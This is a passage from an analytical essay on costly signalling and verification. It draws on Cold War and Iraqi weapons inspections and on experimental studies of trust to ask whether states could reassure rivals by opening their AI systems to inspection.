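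The Soviet hosts did not hide everything from the visiting experts. At one site, the experts found a chamber for testing how explosions spread germs. David Hoffman's history *The Dead Hand* describes how a technician at another site said that the laboratory was working on smallpox, which the hosts then denied. The experts left more convinced than before that the Soviet Union had a weapons programme.

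The Soviet officials were guilty but still let the inspectors in, apparently because they thought they could hide enough. The inspectors learned more from what went wrong than from Moscow's willingness to receive them.

In December 1991, Alibek joined a Soviet delegation to four American sites. At Pine Bluff in Arkansas, where the United States had once produced biological weapons, he found a toxicology research centre in the old buildings. He later wrote that he saw no sign of an active weapons programme, but the delegation's official report claimed that the Americans had one.

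Some of the Soviet visitors had a strong interest in finding an American weapons programme, because they had spent years justifying their own work as a response to one. An honest report would have suggested that the threat was imaginary. A benign state that opens its laboratories may therefore fail to persuade a rival that sends people whose budgets depend on distrust.

President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the Soviet biological weapons programme in 1992, and Russia, Britain and the United States agreed on further visits that September. Experts inspected several civilian sites, but the talks broke down before the experts could enter Russia's military biological laboratories, whose contents had been in dispute since Soviet times.

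### Why did nobody believe Iraq?

After the Gulf War, in April 1991, the UN Security Council ordered Iraq to declare and give up its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons programmes and its longer-range missiles. Iraq opened its sites under compulsion rather than voluntarily, but its case still shows how past lies can make later true statements harder to believe.

Iraq hid much of its weapons programme from the first inspectors in 1991. That summer it secretly destroyed many of the weapons it had hidden, without keeping complete records. When it revealed this in 1992, inspectors could not confirm how many it had destroyed and suspected that it had kept the rest.

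In July 1995, Iraq admitted that it had produced biological agents for weapons. The following month Hussein Kamel, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law, who had run the weapons programmes, fled to Jordan. Iraq then admitted that it had loaded those agents into bombs and missile warheads, and handed over hundreds of thousands of pages of documents. The new disclosures were more accurate than its earlier declarations, but they also proved that it had been lying for four years.

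*Cheater's Dilemma* (2020), by the political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer, examines Iraq's choice about whether to admit its past cheating to weapons inspectors. Inspectors could catch Iraq in a lie if it concealed the cheating, but a confession would give them more reason to doubt that it had revealed everything, and Iraq might still be punished. Saddam's government was also divided about how much to reveal, and lower officials did not always cooperate with inspectors even when their leaders wanted them to.

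Iraq's obstruction also came partly from the fear of attack that Coe and Vaynman describe. Outsiders could not easily tell whether Iraq was obstructing out of fear, because its officials were confused, or to hide an arsenal.

In December 2002, Iraq declared that it had no banned weapons. Inspectors found no active programme in the months before the war, but they could not quickly clear up every gap in records from a decade earlier. The United States and its allies invaded in March 2003. The American-led Iraq Survey Group later concluded that Iraq had destroyed its chemical stockpile in 1991 and had no significant stocks left.

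### How much do these cases prove?

Successful cases of openness are easier to find than failed ones. An agreement such as the INF Treaty leaves signatures, inspection reports and anniversary conferences, while an offer that a rival ignored may leave only a classified memo. We also can't count the hostile states that passed an inspection and never admitted what they had hidden.

Bowen examined nine cases in which Soviet leaders tried to reassure the United States during the Cold War, and judged that American officials understood the signal correctly in five. He chose the cases to test competing theories, so this is not a general success rate for reassurance. In some of the five, including the troop cuts of 1960 and 1988, officials understood the signal but did not change their view of Soviet intentions.

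The effects of openness also can't be separated from everything else that happened at the end of the Cold War. Gorbachev admitted inspectors while his economy was weakening, his political system was changing and he was getting to know Reagan. Lebow (1999), in *The rise and fall of the Cold War in comparative perspective*, warns that even a focus on Gorbachev's policies is too narrow, because the Cold War had been changing before he took power.

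Forsberg (1999), in *Power, interests and trust*, tries to separate some of these causes by comparing two disputes. Gorbachev accepted the unification of Germany inside NATO but refused to give Japan the disputed Kurile Islands. Yet Germany was no more powerful than Japan, and the German question mattered more to Moscow. Forsberg thinks trust explains much of the difference. The comparison makes it less likely that Soviet weakness was the only cause, but Germany and Japan differed in many other ways, and neither dispute tested the effect of opening a weapons programme.

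### What carries over to AI?

The INF inspectors could count missiles and watch crews destroy them. Roland Lajoie, who led the American inspectors at a Soviet missile elimination in 1988, says in *The INF Treaty* that his team had complete access during its preliminary inspection. An AI developer could delete a model's weights in front of inspectors, but another copy might fit on a few storage drives elsewhere. Chips are more like missiles because inspectors can count them.

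Large sites were also hard to hide. Satellites found the Krasnoyarsk radar, and its location and the direction it faced were enough to show that it broke a treaty. A data centre looks the same whatever its chips are doing, so in this respect AI is more like biology than missiles. In biology, vaccine research and weapons research can use the same equipment, a small team can do serious harm, and visitors depend heavily on what the staff tell them.

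The nuclear test experiment is a better model for AI than a general tour because its scientists agreed to measure one disputed quantity and did so in a way that revealed little else. Two governments might likewise agree to measure how much computing power a declared training run used.

Iraq's experience suggests that if a state that has hidden a dangerous AI project quietly deletes the model and the training records, it may later be unable to prove that it stopped. It would do better to preserve the records and let the rival, or an inspector both sides trust, watch it delete the model. Even then, confessing to the project could make the rival wonder what else the state had concealed.

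Soviet generals feared that inspectors would expose military secrets, and American companies would have objected to Soviet inspectors in their laboratories. AI companies have similar secrets, and a president who overruled their objections might send a stronger signal. But a rival would also have to consider whether the next president would continue to allow access.

The greatest difference between these weapons programmes and AI may be the pace of change. The INF Treaty gave the two sides three years to destroy their missiles, which changed little while inspectors counted them. Bush could spend much of 1989 reviewing his policy towards Moscow without the Soviet army becoming many times stronger. AI changes much faster. If a government took as long to answer an offer of openness, its rival might already have replaced the systems it had offered to show.

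## Do people who receive costly signals believe them?

The calculations so far assume that a receiving state revises its trust as Bayes' rule requires, but real people may not. Researchers have tested this assumption by studying how students, ordinary citizens and members of Israel's parliament respond to signals, though none of the experiments involved access to AI and several concerned threats rather than reassurance.

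### Kydd's game in the laboratory

Yoder and Haynes paid 321 people, almost all undergraduates, to play Kydd's two-round reassurance game at a Purdue University laboratory. They held 18 sessions, each with 24 to 43 games, and collected 8,046 observations.

Each game paired players at random and assigned each a type, benign or hostile. Players knew their own type but only the chance that their partner was benign, which was one third, one half or two thirds. The first round was worth 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8, 1 or 2 times as much as the second. The second round used the payoffs given earlier, converted to amounts between $0 and $1.

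After seeing what their partner had done in the first round, players guessed the partner's type, earning 50 cents if they were right, and stated how confident they were. The experiment therefore measured players' beliefs as well as their actions.

| What Kydd's model predicts | What the players did |
|---|---|
| The higher the stakes, the more likely it is that a cooperative signal comes from a benign player | Benign players sent under 60% of these signals at the lowest stakes and nearly 85% at the highest |
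| Middling stakes are best for building trust between benign players | Second-round cooperation between benign pairs peaked at stakes of 0.6, at just over 40% |
| When trust is high, benign pairs always cooperate in the second round | They did so at most 54% of the time, at stakes of 1 |
| When trust is low, benign pairs always cooperate in the second round if the stakes are 0.8 or 1 | They ended in conflict 60–80% of the time at stakes between 0.4 and 1 |

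The results support Kydd's explanation of how signals work. Hostile players cooperated much less once the stakes rose from 0.2 to 0.4, while benign players cooperated about equally often up to 0.6 and less often above that. Too many hostile players imitated benign ones at low stakes, and too few benign players took the risk at high stakes. Players seemed to understand this, since their trust rose more when a partner had cooperated at higher stakes.

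The results contradict Kydd's claim that benign states can reassure each other however little trust they start with. His model predicts that the range of suitable stakes narrows as trust falls, so some failures at low trust were likely. The failures at high trust are harder to explain, because with a two-thirds chance that the partner was benign, a benign player should have cooperated in the second round even if the first had revealed nothing.

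Many players were too pessimistic and earned less as a result. In games where cooperating in the first round would have earned them more, benign players refused 43.4 percent of the time. With high trust and stakes of 0.6, for example, players who cooperated in the first round earned an average of 91 cents over the game, while those who refused earned 65 cents.

Players who refused were also worse at judging their partners. When a partner cooperated, their trust in the partner rose by about 19 percentage points, compared with 25 for players who had cooperated themselves. They guessed the partner's type correctly 65 percent of the time, compared with 79 percent for those who had cooperated. Practice did not change how people played.

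Yoder and Haynes conclude that some people assume the worst out of habit, not as a rational response to insecurity. This partly supports offensive realists such as Rosato, whose theory describes some of the players well but doesn't explain why others took the risk.

If some benign governments are this pessimistic, a state's refusal to open its AI systems is weaker evidence of hostility. Suppose a state thinks there is a 50 percent chance that its rival is benign, and that 57 percent of benign states but 15 percent of hostile ones would open their systems. If the rival refuses, the state should lower its estimate to 34 percent. If every benign state would open its systems, a refusal would prove the rival hostile.

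#### Would officials behave like students?

The players risked a dollar or two, not their country's security. Yoder and Haynes think officials might act more rationally than students, in which case real states would cooperate more often than the players did. But the players studied economics at a highly ranked programme and may have understood the game unusually well.

In *Re-Assessing Elite-Public Gaps in Political Behavior* (2022), the political scientist Joshua Kertzer compared political elites with ordinary citizens more broadly, using 162 pairs of experimental results, with one result from each group in every pair. He found that political scientists overstate how differently the two groups make decisions.

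Players in the laboratory were also spared most of what makes intentions hard to judge. They knew the exact chance that their partner was benign, and they always saw correctly whether the partner had cooperated. Officials have to estimate that chance and may misread whether a rival has cooperated. They also have a great deal of other information about the rival. *Abstraction and Detail in Experimental Design* (Kertzer and four colleagues, 2023) found that adding detail to a scenario weakened the effect being tested. A signal that stands out in a simple game might therefore make less difference to an official who has followed the rival for twenty years.

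### Reassurance works best on those who need it least

In 2015, Iran agreed to limit its nuclear programme and accept inspections in return for sanctions relief. Americans disagreed sharply about whether this showed anything about Iran's intentions. In *The Price of Peace* (2019), Kertzer, Rathbun and Rathbun used the deal in two survey experiments on the American public. Most models treat a signal's cost as a property of the act itself. The experiments tested whether a signal's effect also depends on what the receiver already believes.

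People who needed reassurance least were the most likely to change their minds, so information about a costly signal moved people's beliefs further apart. Kertzer and colleagues attribute this to motivated scepticism, the tendency to accept evidence that fits one's general outlook and look for faults in evidence that doesn't.

Average trust can rise even as opinions polarise. Suppose half of B's officials are doves who put the chance that A is benign at 60 percent, and the other half are hawks who put it at 20 percent. When A opens its AI systems, the doves' trust rises to 80 percent. The hawks suspect a trick, so their trust rises only to 22 percent, rather than the 40 percent Bayes' rule would give if they found the act as informative as the doves did. Average trust rises from 40 to 51 percent, just above the 50 percent threshold for cooperating, but the gap between the groups grows from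 40 to 58 percentage points.

Whether B cooperates then depends on which officials influence its leader. *Advisers and Aggregation in Foreign Policy Decision-Making* (2024), also co-written by Kertzer, examined 2,685 foreign policy discussions between American presidents and their advisers from 1947 to 1988. Presidents were more likely to choose conflict when hawks dominated the discussion, even after accounting for the president's own views.

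The Iran deal may be an unusually divisive example. It was already a partisan issue in the United States, so some people who dismissed Iran's concessions may have been expressing distrust of the president who negotiated the deal. An offer to open AI systems might divide people less if it came before the parties had taken sides.

#### Hostile acts are easier to believe

People may give hostile acts more weight than friendly ones. In the survey experiment *Quick on the Draw*, a representative sample of Americans took another state's mobilisation of a small part of its army as a believable sign of aggression, but did not see the withdrawal of even a large part as conciliatory.

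The study calls this a negativity bias, but some of the difference may be reasonable. A hostile state has good reason to withdraw troops to lull its rival, while a benign state has little reason to mobilise them to look threatening. The result is still discouraging for a state that plans to build trust through many small acts of openness. If B's public responds in the same way, one unexplained locked room in A's data centres might reduce trust by more than ten uneventful visits increase it.

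#### Legislators and committees

*Tying Hands, Sinking Costs, and Leader Attributes* (2018), by Keren Yarhi-Milo, Kertzer and Jonathan Renshon, tested costly signals on members of the Knesset, Israel's parliament. Both public commitments and sunk costs affected how resolved the legislators thought a state was. But legislators differed greatly in how believable they found the signals, and these differences were related to their general views on foreign policy, not to their military or political experience.

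The Knesset study shows that experienced politicians can respond to costly signals roughly as the theory predicts. But it measured whether they thought a state would stand firm, not whether they thought it was benign. As Yoder argues, benign intent is harder for a state to show.

Governments also usually rely on groups to judge their rivals. In a large experiment reported in *Diplomacy by Committee* (2025), by Carly Wayne, Kertzer and two colleagues, groups began with a higher estimate of an adversary's resolve than individuals did, and changed it less when they received new information. If groups judge hostility in the same way, a state should signal early, before a rival's national security staff has settled on a first impression.

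Group discussion doesn't seem to remove bias against an adversary's proposals. *Hawkish Biases and Group Decision-Making* (2022) reports three experiments, including a test of reactive devaluation, the tendency to think less of a proposal because an adversary made it. Groups were as prone to this as individuals. A rival might therefore judge an offer to open AI systems more fairly if a third country proposed it.

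### When senders and receivers see different costs

Experiments can isolate the effect of a costly signal, which the historical cases could not do. *Are Costly Signals More Credible?* (Quek 2016) tested sunk costs in an experiment. Senders with high resolve were more likely to pay an extra cost, as the theory predicts, so the payment was evidence of resolve. But receivers did not respond to it as the theory predicts.

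This would be the worst result for a state, A, that opens its AI systems to a rival, B. A would reveal some of its training methods and believe it had made its intentions plain, while B carried on as before. A might then take B's indifference as a sign of hostility, because it would expect a benign B to welcome the gesture.

People can also trust costly signals too much. In *Real-effort and Communication*, Bradley (2024) varied how much effort it took to send a promise. Recipients trusted promises that took more effort more often, but the people who sent them were not significantly more trustworthy. When Bradley asked recipients directly, they did not say that these promises were more reliable.

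Receivers rewarded uninformative effort in Bradley's experiment and gave too little weight to an informative payment in Quek's. These errors don't cancel out, because a receiving state could make both. It could ignore a benign rival's sacrifice, and it could trust a hostile rival for running an exhausting programme of tours, briefings and technical workshops that does the rival no harm.

A can reduce the first danger by telling B which methods it expects to lose and why a hostile state would lose more. B's analysts can then check the argument instead of having to work it out. The explanation alone is cheap talk, but it can help B interpret the costly signal.

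### How one misread act can start a lasting conflict

In the experiments above, people knew what the other side had done and had to decide what it meant. A state may not even be sure what its rival did. Acemoglu and Wolitzky distinguish this misperception from mistrust. It does the most damage when it leads to misunderstanding, because one side then doesn't know what the other thinks it saw.

Their example is Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan as Speaker of the US House of Representatives. Most Americans thought the visit was consistent with existing policy, while China saw it as a significant escalation. If Americans didn't know how Beijing saw the visit, they would think China's response was unprovoked.

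In their model, this can continue indefinitely. Suppose A and B are both benign and each thinks the other is 80 percent likely to be benign. They have the payoffs given at the start, take turns acting first, and have a 5 percent chance of mistaking a cooperative act for a hostile one. A benign state that acts first will cooperate if its trust is above about 35 percent. This threshold is lower than the usual one half because a benign rival will respond in kind, so the first state can no longer exploit it by refusing to cooperate.

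1. A opens one of its AI systems. B's engineers mistake a harmless test program for an attempt to spy on them, and B's trust in A falls from 80 to 17 percent.
2. When B's turn comes to act first, it refuses to cooperate, because 17 percent is below the threshold.
3. A sees the refusal but doesn't know about the engineers' mistake. It allows for the possibility that one side has misread the other, but its trust in B still falls to 28 percent, so it refuses too.
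4. B expected a refusal from A whether A was benign or hostile, so it learns nothing from it. The same is true of each later refusal, and the two states never cooperate again.

If A had known about the mistake, it would have understood why B refused and kept trusting B. It would have opened another system at its next turn, and B would have had a 95 percent chance of reading the act correctly.

Better intelligence doesn't necessarily solve the problem. If the chance of a misreading is 1 percent instead of 5, mistakes are rarer, but B is more confident in what it thinks it saw. A single mistake then lowers B's trust to 4 percent, and A's trust falls to 7 percent after B refuses.

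Acemoglu and Wolitzky also consider states that remember only the rival's latest act, so each generation of officials inherits a quarrel without knowing how it began. After enough time, a misreading in any of many earlier rounds could have started the quarrel. It is then no longer strong evidence that the rival is hostile, and a benign state tries cooperating again. With the numbers above, this happens every third round if the chance of a misreading is 5 percent, but only every fourteenth round if it is 1 percent.

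They compare this pattern to the civil wars between Colombia's Liberal and Conservative parties. The parties fought, made peace and fought again from 1851 until a power-sharing agreement in 1957. Hard-line leaders arranged that agreement, so the parties didn't have to become friendlier before they could stop fighting.

The model assumes that a hostile state never acts peacefully, so one friendly act, correctly seen, proves that a state is benign. This is too optimistic, because a hostile A might open a system that it had cleaned beforehand, and B would then have reason to stay suspicious even after correcting its mistake. The model also assumes that states care only about the current round. That assumption is too pessimistic, since a government that valued decades of peace might risk another friendly act even when its trust was very low.

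B may also draw conclusions from messages that A meant for someone else. Acemoglu and Wolitzky describe research by DellaVigna and colleagues on Croatian villages that could receive Serbian radio. The stations broadcast nationalist material for Serbian listeners, and Croatians in those villages voted more for extreme Croatian nationalist parties. Similarly, when a president promises American voters victory in the AI race, Chinese leaders hear that promise too, whatever American diplomats in Beijing are saying about restraint.

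### How Chinese military researchers read AlphaGo

Google DeepMind did not intend AlphaGo as a signal to the Chinese government in 2016, but Chinese military researchers associated the program with American state power. Patell and Guest take this finding from a 2025 Columbia University dissertation by W. Xiao.

The dissertation draws on more than 11,000 Chinese military publications. It uses synthetic control, which combines comparable cases to estimate what would have happened without an event. Xiao estimates that AlphaGo led the Chinese military to publish significantly more about AI, and calls AlphaGo a "Sputnik moment" for China, after the Soviet satellite that alarmed Americans in 1957.

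Publications are an imperfect guide to what a government believes. Military researchers may cite a foreign breakthrough because it helps them win funding, and their leaders may not share their views. The articles also show that the researchers were impressed by American power, but not that they thought the United States was hostile. Still, even a board-game program affected how they saw a rival state, and Chinese officials' alarm over Mythos in 2026 suggests that a model with obvious military uses can have a larger effect.

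If Chinese officials see American companies as part of the state, openness by those companies might reassure Beijing even if Washington had no part in it. But those officials would also hold Washington responsible for everything else the companies do. If a lab admitted Chinese testers, Beijing's trust in the United States could rise, then fall again if a competitor released a new hacking tool the following week. American officials face the same problem in judging Chinese companies. The more closely they think a company follows Beijing's orders, the more they will treat both its openness and its secrecy as evidence of Beijing's intentions.

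Asking each side to imagine the other's position may not help. In *Perspective Taking and the Security Dilemma* (2024), Kertzer, Ryan Brutger and Kai Quek surveyed people in China and the United States. They found signs of security dilemma thinking in both countries, especially among Chinese respondents. Asking respondents to consider the other country's point of view affected which policies they preferred, but often made them favour escalation. Someone who imagines how threatened a rival feels may conclude that the rival is about to attack.

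A record of restraint may be more persuasive than a single act of openness. Patell and Guest cite a 2021 study by Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro, which found that assurances are more believable from a state with a reputation for restraint. The United States and China would each have to build that reputation through how they use AI over several years, and opening their systems once could not replace it.

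B's officials also need time to consider what they have seen. *Shooting from the Hip*, by Brian Rathbun, Caleb Pomeroy and Kertzer, combines an experiment on time pressure with studies of Cold War officials. It finds that people favour retaliation and standing firm when they rely on intuition, but tend towards diplomacy when they think carefully. If A waits until B fears that A is months away from dominance, B's officials may have to judge the offer in days.
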